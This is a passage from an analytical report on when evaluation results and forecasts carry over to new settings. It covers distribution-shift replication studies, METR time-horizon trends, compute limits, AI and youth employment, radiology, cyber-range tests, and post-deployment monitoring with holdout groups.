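Jin and colleagues tested these assumptions on two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same social science experiments. In the Pipeline project, 25 laboratories studied moral judgement in 29 populations. In Many Labs 1, 36 sites repeated well-known findings, such as the effect of describing a choice in terms of gains or losses. Together, the projects provide 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. For each hypothesis and every pair of sites, the researchers used all the data from one site and only the covariates from the other to predict the second site's result. They then checked whether the 95% prediction intervals had valid coverage, meaning that they contained the actual result about 95% of the time.

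| Assumption | Coverage | Width |
|---|---|---|
| No shift of any kind | Too low | Too narrow |
| Covariate shift only | Too low, sometimes lower than without any adjustment | Too narrow |
| Worst-case conditional shift | Valid | Too wide to be efficient |
| Conditional shift limited by covariate shift | Valid | Substantially narrower than the worst case |

Adjusting for political ideology, gender, age, education and income did not reliably bring an estimate closer to the other site's result. It could also lower coverage, because the adjusted intervals left out the remaining uncertainty. The worst-case method's intervals were much wider than necessary, even though the researchers used the data to decide how large a shift to allow, which no real user could do.

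In the standardised measures, the conditional shift was usually smaller than the covariate shift. This seems to contradict earlier studies. Jin and colleagues cite work by Lu and colleagues on experiments that tested programmes to move welfare recipients into jobs. In those experiments, changes in the covariates explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different quantities. In the invented trial, the part of $\varphi$ that the covariates predict might have a standard deviation of only 2 minutes, compared with 20 for the rest. If both parts then shift by 0.07 standard deviations, the covariate shift changes the average by 0.14 minutes and the conditional shift changes it by 1.4, so the covariates explain only 9% of the total change. Reweighting by weak predictors therefore corrects little of the change, but the standardised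 shift in those predictors can still indicate how different two places are.

The result depends heavily on the choice of measures. When Jin and colleagues left out the standardisation, or used a less stable measure of covariate shift, the pattern disappeared or the intervals became much wider. The less stable measure divides by the spread of $\varphi_P(X)$, which is close to zero when the covariates predict little. The researchers had good reasons for their choice, but they made it while working with these two projects. Both projects consist of social science experiments, so trials of AI tools would be a useful independent check.

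Jin and colleagues offer a model of why the pattern might arise. Imagine dividing a population into a huge number of small, equally common types of people, defined by both recorded and unrecorded characteristics. In the new place, each type becomes slightly more or less common at random. Recorded and unrecorded characteristics then shift by similar amounts. The outcome also depends on who receives the treatment, which the researchers keep at the same proportion everywhere. If $\delta$ is the strength of the random changes and $n_P$ and $n_Q$ are the sample sizes, the typical squared sizes of the two measures are

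$$t_X^2 \approx \frac{1}{n_P} + \frac{1}{n_Q} + \delta^2, \qquad t_{Y\mid X}^2 \approx \frac{1}{n_P} + \frac{1}{n_Q} + \rho\,\delta^2,$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the unexplained variation in $\varphi$ that comes from people's characteristics and not from the random assignment or other noise. Since $\rho$ can't exceed 1, the conditional shift tends to be the smaller of the two. Other models could produce the same pattern, as the researchers acknowledge.

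### Where the visible shift stops being a guide

Jin and colleagues limit their conclusion to settings like these replication projects, where everyone tries to follow the same procedure but many small accidents make the sites differ. They exclude cases where researchers deliberately change the experimental materials or recruit university students at one site and middle-aged people at another. Such changes have a particular direction, so the random model doesn't apply.

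Most social changes that worry evaluators are deliberate in this way. The previous section described a trial in which an AI tool raised the share of problems solved by 17 points. Suppose a second company has the same mix of novices and experts but requires a supervisor to approve every answer, which cuts the novices' gain from 20 points to 8. The true average effect is $0.8 \times 8 + 0.2 \times 5 = 7.4$ points. The two workforces look the same, so $t_X$ is almost zero, and the method gives a narrow interval around 17, far from the true effect.

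People who adapt to a system can cause the same problem. If applicants learn to write whatever a hiring model rewards, their ages and education stay the same while the meaning of their letters changes. A worst-case bound could cover such a change if the analyst allowed a large enough distance, but the interval might then be too wide to support any decision. Jin and colleagues' method seems a reasonable starting point for a repeat of the trial at a similar firm under the same rules.

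### A rule that nobody has tried

More data from the past can't make up for a lack of variety in the past. Let $a$ be 1 if a company requires supervisors' approval and 0 if it doesn't, and write the average outcome for people with characteristics $x$ as

$$g(x) + a\,h(x).$$

If no company in the data ever required approval, then $a = 0$ throughout and the data do not depend on $h$. Every test in this section would give the same result whether approval has no effect or makes the tool useless. An analyst who added more such companies, however large, could learn more about $g$ but nothing about $h$.

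Even for familiar kinds of change, the number of environments tested matters more than the number of people. Suppose the benefits office picks ten districts at random and establishes beyond doubt that its system works equally well in all of them. The system could still fail in as many as 26% of all districts, because a sample of ten would then miss every failing district about 5% of the time. Testing a million claimants in each of the ten would not lower that limit. The limit also applies only to districts as they were when the office sampled them, so it might not hold after a new national eligibility rule, which would change them all.

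An analyst judging an untried rule therefore needs an argument about the mechanism, such as a model of how long answers will wait for approval, or must try the rule somewhere. If a company introduces approval for a few randomly chosen teams, $a$ varies for the first time, and comparing those teams with the rest gives an estimate of $h$. The estimate will be imprecise with only a few teams, and it may not hold once every team competes for the same supervisors.

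## Forecasts about AI that depend on institutions and investment

Someone forecasting what AI will do to a country by 2035 can't test the next decade's laws and budgets the way a company can test an approval rule on a few randomly chosen teams, so the forecaster has to account for them differently. In a trend extrapolation, the forecaster extends a past curve and assumes that whatever drove it will continue. A conditional forecast applies only under stated circumstances, such as a law or a level of investment. An unconditional forecast gives a single probability averaged over all the circumstances the forecaster considers possible.

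Let $E$ be some event, such as AI systems doing most of a profession's work by 2050. Let $C$ mean that investment continues and $R$ that governments restrict it. Then

$$P(E) = P(E \mid C)\,P(C) + P(E \mid R)\,P(R).$$

Suppose a forecaster gives the event a 60% chance if investment continues and a 20% chance if governments restrict it, and thinks continuation is 70% likely. The unconditional forecast is $0.7 \times 60\% + 0.3 \times 20\% = 48\%$. After an election, the forecaster lowers the chance of continuation to 30%, and the forecast falls to $0.3 \times 60\% + 0.7 \times 20\% = 32\%$. No new technical evidence has appeared, but a reader who sees only the 48% and the 32% may think that research has run into trouble. If the conditional figures are published too, readers can see that only the chance of continuation changed, and can substitute their own view of the politics.

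### What a restriction would change

A conditional forecast can still mislead someone who wants to know what a restriction would achieve, since legislators may restrict AI because it is advancing quickly.

| Progress | Chance that legislators restrict AI | Chance of the event with restrictions | Chance without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Slow | 20% | 10% | 30% |

If legislators restricted AI whatever its pace, the event would have a 30% chance, compared with 55% if they never did. The conditional forecasts are much closer together, at 40% in futures with restrictions and 47% in futures without them. This is because fast progress makes the event more likely, and progress is fast in three quarters of the futures with restrictions but only a third of those without. Both conditional forecasts are correct, but a government that used them to judge the policy would miss most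 of its effect.

Conditional forecasts are also harder to check. If a forecast of 60% applies only if governments don't restrict investment, and they do restrict it, nobody will find out whether 60% was a good forecast.

### The length of tasks AI can complete

The trend that forecasters extrapolate most often is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI agent should succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks, runs each agent on the same ones, and fits a curve of roughly this form:

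$$\Pr(\text{success on a task of length } t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}.$$

The horizon is $h$, since the formula gives 50% when $t = h$, and $k$ measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works. The agent is usually several times faster than a person.

METR updated the measure in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, a 40-hour horizon would grow to about 400 hours after one year and 4,000 after two, or roughly two years of full-time work. If growth returned to METR's older estimate of a doubling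 every seven months, the horizon would be about 130 hours after one year and 430 after two.

These figures depend on the choice of tasks. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and each has clear instructions and a result that a program can check. The human times come from people new to the project, who would take longer than someone who already knows it. METR had warned that its previous set of tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The new set includes much longer tasks, but most of its human times are estimates.

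Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Moving from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who fits one straight line to the whole range will mistake some of the rapid growth in task length for progress in ability.

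Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people affect the trend in time horizons less than their level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler found that allowing for these errors never changed the doubling time by more than 10%, while a systematic error could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. A horizon estimated at 40 hours could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. But at the current pace, horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in just over four months, so even this error would barely move a forecast for 2030. An error that grows with the length of the task could move it more. ErnestScribbler suspects such an error because METR may have given the harder tasks to more capable people, but could not test for it without more data.

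### Better benchmark results and ordinary work

The trend is less informative about work that no program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The newest models came closer to a useful design than those of a year earlier, but METR has too few tasks of this kind to fit a trend yet.

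*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with figures OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% reliability, the time horizon on this work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Naam also inferred horizons for the same models from their general benchmark scores, and these were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The gap widened between June and October. For forecasting, this matters more than the gap's size, because a constant gap would only delay a given ability by a year or two.

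Some of this gap may come from the comparison itself. Naam's longer horizons are inferred from another index rather than measured on METR's tasks, and staff may give AI tasks that nobody could complete from the instructions. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a similar gap in its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the organisation, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees. Employment forecasts that start from the time horizon therefore need a separate estimate of how far success on checkable tasks carries over to the rest of a job.

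### What could bend the trend

*METR Time Horizons*, a post written after METR revised its tasks in January 2026, made an early forecast that the pace would drop in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. (Reinforcement learning is the later stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results.) For example, if a company's budget quadrupled in a year and the share for reinforcement learning rose from 1% to 40%, spending on it would grow 160-fold. After that, it couldn't grow much faster than the budget. The post gave the pace at the time as tenfold a year. A doubling every 3.6 months is the same pace, so the slowdown had not appeared by November.

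Export rules could slow some AI developers and leave others unaffected. In November, the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to this computing power entirely, according to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). That may not happen, because companies can apply for licences or find other suppliers. If it does, the effect would appear first among Chinese models, and a chart of the world's best models might not change.

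Companies could also bend the public trend without slowing down. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use. METR publishes a model's time horizon only once the model is public. If the best public model is $g$ months behind the best internal one and both improve at the current pace, the internal horizon is longer by a factor of

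$$2^{g/3.6}.$$

A six-month lag gives a factor of 3.2, and a one-year lag gives about 10. If a company stopped releasing models, its public curve would flatten while its internal curve kept rising. A forecaster who mistook the flat curve for a technical limit would badly underestimate the company's internal progress, although the forecast would still be accurate for the models its customers could use.

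Outside evaluators with access to unreleased models can narrow this gap, but their reports take time. METR (2026) recorded its observations about Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and published them on 9 November. The trend implies growth of about 35% over those 47 days.

### Computing power and better algorithms

Forecasters have often used computing power as a stand-in for capability, because chips and data centres are easier to count than ideas. Recent evidence from Anthropic makes it less certain that restricting computing power would directly slow progress, as this approach implies. Jared Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) responds to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies adopt common limits and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. The limits would rest partly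 on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, including some that set new standards of performance. He attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* gives his figures on how much capability can rise without a change in pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on the index, compared with 149 for o3.

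A cap of $10^{26}$ operations on each training run would therefore have left most of that year's Claude models unaffected. A cap on pretraining loss could fail for a different reason. Kaplan warns that it might push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which would change the relation between loss and capability, as Lucas would have expected. A forecast that assumes governments restrict compute needs to specify what they limit, such as training operations or pretraining loss.

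Restricting the computing power that companies use for research might have a larger effect. Developers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need both researchers and chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

$$\text{rate of software progress} \propto (\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}.$$

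If AI makes researchers ten times as productive and research compute stays constant, progress becomes $10^{0.55} \approx 3.5$ times as fast. If research compute also quadruples, progress becomes about 6.6 times as fast. A freeze on research compute that prevented this increase would slow the company's progress by nearly half, even if each training run were small.

Josh You calculates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computing power, and that once this is counted, AI's own contribution to Anthropic's faster progress falls below half. METR had estimated it at about 80%. A policy limiting research compute would slow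 progress more if Tadepalli is right than if METR is. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement without the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

Better algorithms may also need large training runs to deliver most of their benefit. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a technique that improves efficiency by 10% in a small run and fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. Under a strict cap, researchers would lose most of that gain. Davidson thinks the effect is probably small given how companies measure their progress, but says companies would have to publish more data to confirm this.

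Some extrapolations assume that none of these limits will apply. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI must be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive to double the company's overall pace. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, the "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, draws a similar conclusion from the same evidence, but adds that governments could stop the companies or the companies could stop themselves. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic reports the share of its research that AI performs and how it allocates computing power, and expects these numbers to change if companies coordinate to slow down.

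### What moves an expert's date

Researchers who survey experts usually ask for a date. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute polled experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) in April and May 2026. One question was when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

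The assumption hides part of the uncertainty about institutions. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that the milestone will not arrive this century, perhaps because governments prevent it, and gives 2050 as the median date if it does. This forecaster's overall chance of arrival by 2050 is then 35%, not 50%. Another forecaster who is certain that the milestone will arrive could give the same survey answer.

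A revised date is just as ambiguous. In the example at the start of this section, the forecaster gave a 48% chance by 2050, which puts the median date just after that year. After the election, the forecaster lowered the chance to 32%, which moved the median date much later, though their opinion of the technology had not changed. A survey could separate views of the technology from expectations about investment and restrictions by asking for a date under continued investment, a date under a specified restriction, and the probability of each condition. Repeating the questions soon would also help, because the panel answered before METR published either its assessment of Anthropic or its November update.

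### Young workers in three countries

Forecasting AI's effects on society requires predicting how people and institutions will react, and there are no records of reactions to a future technology. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, propose experiments in which people encounter a simulated technology under different hypothetical rules. In their work on self-driving cars, people preferred cars that save as many lives as possible when answering as citizens, but cars that protect the passengers when answering as buyers. Such answers may not predict behaviour once the technology is familiar, and Rahwan and colleagues acknowledge that the world they simulate may never exist. For employment, economists can at least compare countries where the same AI tools arrived at about the same time under different labour laws.

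The results so far differ:

- In the United States, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.
- In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total headcount shows no discernible fall, according to the Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026).
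- Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026).

Institutions could explain the contrast between France and the United States. French employers find it harder to dismiss permanent staff, so they would probably respond to AI by hiring fewer people. American employers can both hire fewer people and dismiss existing staff.

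But the studies measure different things, and this alone could produce the contrast. For example, a firm might have 1,000 employees, 100 of them young, and each year lose 25 young employees and hire 25 more. If it cuts youth hiring by 20%, to 20 people, it has 95 young employees after a year. Youth hiring has fallen by 20%, youth employment by 5%, and total headcount by 0.5%, which would be hard to detect statistically. If the firm keeps hiring 20 a year, youth employment will eventually also be down 20%. So a French firm and an American one could have made the same choice, even if researchers recorded a fall in hiring at one and a fall in youth employment at the other.

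The Canadian results count against a simple explanation based on dismissal rules. Canada's rules are closer to American ones than to French ones, so if they were decisive, its results should resemble the American ones, and they don't. Youth hiring in Canada fell both in jobs exposed to AI and in jobs that aren't, which suggests a common cause, such as a weak economy, though AI could also have had a smaller effect.

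Researchers could test the institutional explanation by comparing all three countries using the same age group, dates, measure of exposure and outcome. French data could also show whether employers replaced permanent contracts with temporary ones, which would reduce permanent hiring even if just as many young people found work. Until researchers have done this, a forecaster in a fourth country has little basis for adopting one of the three results just because the two countries' labour laws look similar.

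### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

In 2016 the neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Ten years have now passed. *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Mousa, 2025) reports that American residency programmes in diagnostic radiology offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, 4% more than the year before, and that average pay had reached $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025) reports that the number of radiologists at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had grown by 55% since 2016.

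Hinton told Lohr that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. But his advice about training depended on hospitals being free to use the software without a radiologist and on the amount of work staying about the same, as well as on the forecast about image analysis.

Neither condition held. Regulators and insurers have been reluctant to approve or cover software that reads scans on its own, as Mousa explains, so a hospital usually still pays a radiologist to check the result. The hospital also needs to know who is liable if the software misses a tumour. These rules could change quickly, so a ten-year forecast should separately estimate the probability that they will.

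Demand for radiologists could persist even under looser rules. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI halved that time, radiologists could do the same work in 82% of the hours, and a 22% rise in demand for scans would offset the saving. Faster, cheaper scans may lead doctors to order more. If software did all the interpretation, demand would have to rise 56%, which is much less certain.

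The record since 2016 does not show which factor mattered most. The early software also performed worse in hospitals than on benchmarks, so part of the forecast's error was technical. Other professions may not be as safe. Translators, for example, rarely need a licence, and a customer who accepts an imperfect translation can use the software immediately.

### Cyber tests and actual attacks

Forecasters have strong evidence that AI models can carry out cyberattacks, but much less about what happens when someone defends the target. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both OpenAI models compromised a simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network was well protected and had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's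 median cost was $168 per run.

The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The result is therefore a conditional forecast that an attacker with these models, no safeguards and the same initial access would probably succeed against a similar undefended network. To estimate the risk to real companies, a forecaster also has to know how many attackers can get such a model, how often they attack, and how often defenders stop them.

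The low cost makes the last of these especially important. If defenders stop 95% of attacks and the attempts are independent, an attacker needs 20 attempts on average and pays about $3,400 per success. If defenders stop 99.9%, the average cost per success rises to about $168,000. Attempts on a single company are unlikely to be independent, because a security team that has caught one attack will look for the next, but an attacker can avoid that problem by trying a different company each time.

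In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but used no new methods, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

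These reports are consistent with the institute's test, because attackers were mostly using other models, against targets of every kind, and the Centre could count only the attacks that someone noticed. The reports show that the number of attacks can rise sharply well before attackers have the most capable models. The Centre's reassurance about good practice also applies only to the models that attackers had in the autumn of 2026. If open models reached the level of GPT-6.2 Astra, a well-protected but unmonitored network, the kind the institute tested, might no longer be safe. Repeating the test with active defenders, and then with the safeguards on, would give forecasters two of the conditional probabilities they lack.

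## Keeping an evaluation valid after deployment

Nobody can prove in advance that an evaluation will still hold next year, but evaluators can state the conditions their result depends on, and the people who use the system can check whether any have changed. For example, the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's models on a network that nobody was defending, with the models' safeguards switched off. It published those conditions, so readers can tell when its result doesn't apply.

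### What a result should state

Evaluators should report each result with the population, the period, the rules in force, who made the final decision, and the events that would make the result invalid. For example, the benefits office could report that its system correctly answered 84% of 1,000 questions in spring 2026, under that year's eligibility rules. It could add that 80% of the questions came from group A and that claimants decided for themselves what to do with the answers.

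The office can calculate when some changes would void the result. If it tolerates a fall of five points, to 79%, the result is void once group A's share drops below about 63%, because $0.63 \times 90\% + 0.37 \times 60\% \approx 79\%$. A new eligibility rule voids the result on the day it takes effect, at least for the questions the rule covers.

The BenchmarkCard that Raman and colleagues propose covers part of this. The designers of a benchmark fill in one half, once, with facts about how they built it. Anyone who wants to rely on the benchmark fills in the other half by noting whether each fact also holds where they plan to use the system. Raman and colleagues completed a card for the British study in which members of the public consulted chatbots about an illness:

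| Question | Benchmark | Does it hold in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the cases? | Experienced doctors | No, patients write their own |
| Do the cases contain all the necessary information? | Yes | Partly, since patients leave things out |
| One message or a conversation? | One message | No |
| Is the model's answer the final decision? | Yes | No, the user decides |
| What does the score measure? | How often the model is right | No, the result also depends on what users do |

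A hospital that had filled in the right-hand column before launch would have known that the 95% benchmark score was a poor guide to how users would score, but not that they would score 34%. The card also doesn't ask about dates, rules or events that would void the evaluation, so it would look the same in five years even if patients described their symptoms differently by then.

### Staged evaluation

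To find out how much each failed assumption matters, Raman and colleagues propose five steps:

1. Compare the card with the planned use.
2. Collect a small sample of real conversations.
3. Test the model on them, and improve it until the loss of accuracy is acceptable.
4. Rank the assumptions about what people do with the answers, using expert judgement and earlier studies.
5. Run behavioural studies or trials on the most important ones.

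This order puts the cheap tests first, so a developer whose model fails on patients' own messages can fix it before paying for a trial. Sometimes the developer can make an assumption true by changing the service, for instance by sending reminders that make patients more likely to follow the advice.

Raman and colleagues respond to the objection that all this is too expensive by saying that the early tests need few samples and most of the cost comes at the start. That is fair for the first three steps, but the fifth may require a trial with hundreds of people, and some of the cost recurs if users or rules change later. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether BenchmarkCards improve decisions about deployment.

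### An evaluation contract for driverless cars

The records a system produces after deployment can mislead people who treat them as an evaluation. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem with self-driving cars. California has required companies to report how often their test cars "disengage", which roughly means that automated driving stops and a human takes over. A company that tests on difficult roads will report more disengagements than one that tests on easy roads, even if its cars are better. Federal crash reports don't include the miles driven, so a company with more cars on the road will tend to report more crashes.

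Lin and colleagues propose that evaluators write an evaluation contract before they draw comparisons from such records. The contract states the claim, then specifies the outcome, the exposure (how many opportunities there were for that outcome), the conditions of use, how the data came about, and who had access to them. Lin and colleagues don't provide a completed contract. The one below uses their account of Kusano and colleagues' study of cars run by Waymo, and adds rows for the period, the rules, the final decision, and the events that would void the contract.

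| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Waymo's cars crash less often per mile than human drivers in similar conditions |
| Outcome | Crashes, with the same definition for cars and human drivers |
| Exposure | 7.14 million miles without a human driver |
| Conditions | The places, roads and weather in which the cars drove those miles |
| Period | Before the study's publication in 2024 |
| Rules in force | Federal crash reporting as it stood before the revision of June 2025 |
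| Final decision | The software, with no driver to correct it |
| Source of the data | Waymo's mileage records, and a benchmark that the researchers constructed for human drivers |
| Independence | Waymo was involved in the analysis, so outsiders should be able to repeat it |
| Void if | The cars move to roads or weather outside the data, new software changes how they drive, or human drivers' crash rate changes markedly |

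The mileage in the exposure row is enough to support claims about common, minor crashes but hardly any about deaths. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles (a round figure), they would have about 0.07 in the study's 7.14 million miles. Cars as dangerous as human drivers would therefore have a 93% chance of finishing the study without a fatal crash, and cars twice as dangerous would have an 87% chance. Lin and colleagues cite an estimate that it takes hundreds of millions of miles to show a difference in severe outcomes.

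Independence is hard to ensure because Waymo has the mileage data that a fair comparison needs and also has an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues recommend outside audits and controlled access to the data instead of excluding the company. They describe their proposal as conceptual, and it has no track record. Its most practical advice may be to decide before launch what to record, because nobody can reconstruct missing exposure data afterwards.

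### What to monitor, and when the answers arrive

A hospital might use a model to predict which patients will return within 30 days of discharge, and offer follow-up care to those at high risk. The hospital can track several quantities, but the most informative ones become available last.

| Quantity | When the hospital knows it | What a change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' ages, diagnoses and other inputs | At discharge | A different mix of patients, or a new way of recording them |
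| Share of patients the model rates as high-risk | At discharge | The same, in a form that is easier to watch |
| Share of high-risk patients who receive follow-up care | Within days | Staff trust the model more or less, or have less time |
| Readmissions at each level of predicted risk | After 30 days | The relation between inputs and outcome has changed, or follow-up care is having an effect |

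The hospital should also keep a dated log of outside events, such as a new record system or the closure of a clinic nearby. Mukundan and colleagues argue that monitoring has to cover the decision policy as well as the environment. If the hospital starts offering follow-up care at 25% predicted risk instead of 30%, readmissions may fall even if neither the patients nor the model has changed.

An analyst who evaluates a model before all the outcomes are known can misjudge its accuracy. Suppose 20% of patients normally return to hospital within 30 days, half of them in the first ten. Ten days after discharge, only 10% of the latest patients have returned, so a model that predicts 30-day readmissions seems to predict twice as many as occur. The analyst can compare these patients with earlier ones at ten days after discharge. This works unless the timing of returns has changed, for example because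 follow-up care postpones them without preventing them. The delay is much longer for a bank that waits years to see whether borrowers repay, and its oldest complete records may come from a time when the economy was different.

### A group without predictions

Waiting longer doesn't solve the other problem in the table's last row. Suppose the model gives a group of patients a 30% risk of readmission, staff provide follow-up care, and 20% are readmitted. The care may have prevented a third of the readmissions, or it may have done nothing and the model is out of date. The records are the same in both cases because they contain only what happened after staff acted on the prediction.

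A holdout group can separate the two explanations, much like the wards in the first section where staff never saw the model's output. The hospital hides the scores of a small random share of patients, who receive the care staff would give without the model. If 30% of the holdout patients are readmitted, the model is still accurate and acting on its predictions prevents 10 readmissions per 100 patients. If 20% are readmitted, the model is out of date and acting on its predictions prevents no readmissions. If 25% are readmitted, each explanation accounts for half of the gap.

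Getting this information means that some patients go without the predictions, and more of them are readmitted as a result. The table is based on an assumed 10,000 high-risk patients a year and assumed true readmission rates of 30% without the predictions and 20% with them.

| Share in the holdout group | Patients | 95% margin of error for the effect | Extra readmissions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
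| 1% | 100 | ±9.0 points | 10 |
| 5% | 500 | ±4.1 points | 50 |
| 10% | 1,000 | ±3.0 points | 100 |

With 5% held out, the hospital would typically learn after a year that using the predictions prevents about 6 to 14 readmissions per 100 high-risk patients. Halving that range would take more than four times as many patients.

Whether it is acceptable to withhold predictions from some patients depends on what the hospital already knows about their effect. At first, nobody knows whether the predictions help, so the holdout patients don't lose a known benefit. If the model is harmful, like the one that led doctors to withhold radiotherapy from the patients it would have helped, the holdout protects them. After a year of clear benefit, the hospital would be knowingly withholding something that works, and it would need a stronger reason to continue. It could shrink the group to 1%, which would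 still reveal a collapse in the effect, or end the holdout and start a new one only after a major change. If the hospital has too few nurses to follow up every high-risk patient, the holdout does less harm, because the follow-up places go to other patients.

Staff who have worked with the model for years can spoil the comparison, because they may have learned its patterns and apply them to holdout patients too, which makes the predictions look less useful than they are. The comparison can also fail because, in some uses, hiding the prediction doesn't reveal the missing outcome. Mukundan and colleagues point out that an employer sees job performance mainly for the people it hired. Managers who choose without the model's scores still reject most applicants, and nobody finds out how those people would have performed. To learn that, the employer would have to hire some applicants at random, which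 few employers would accept for a skilled job.

### Retesting on a schedule or after an event

An organisation that retests once a year will take six months on average to notice a change that comes at a random time, plus the time it takes for outcomes to become known. Retesting in response to an event can be much faster. The benefits office knows months ahead when new eligibility rules will apply, so it can correct its answer key and test the system before the first claimant is affected.

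A list of events that would void an evaluation only helps if someone recognises those events when they happen. ChatGPT's release was public, but an employer writing such a list in early 2022 would probably not have included it, and cover letters lost their value over many months. Whoever writes the list may also have reasons to keep it short.

An organisation can also let its monitoring data trigger a retest, but false alarms are a problem. If a hospital checks 20 quantities every month and reacts to any change significant at the 5% level, it will get about one false alarm a month even if nothing changes, and staff will soon ignore them. At the 0.1% level it will get about one every four years, but it will be slower to notice small changes. It is probably best to use all three triggers: a short list of events that always require a retest, strict alarms for large unexpected changes, and a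 fixed date to catch whatever the others miss.

A retest is of little use unless failing it has consequences. Mukundan and colleagues propose a "Validity Case", a document that links each claim about people to the evidence for it and sets out what the institution must do when the evidence no longer supports the claim. The institution may have to narrow the permitted use, collect more evidence, withdraw the claim, or reconsider past decisions.

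### Why developers leave safety benchmarks alone

A benchmark's developers are often the people best placed to update it. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of AI safety benchmarks between November 2025 and January 2026. The developers knew that their tests could become outdated as the world changed. One mentioned the recent spread of bad advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic, which an older set of harmful prompts would not cover. Another thought that people's expectations of a model change as their community uses it for longer, so what counts as safe changes too.

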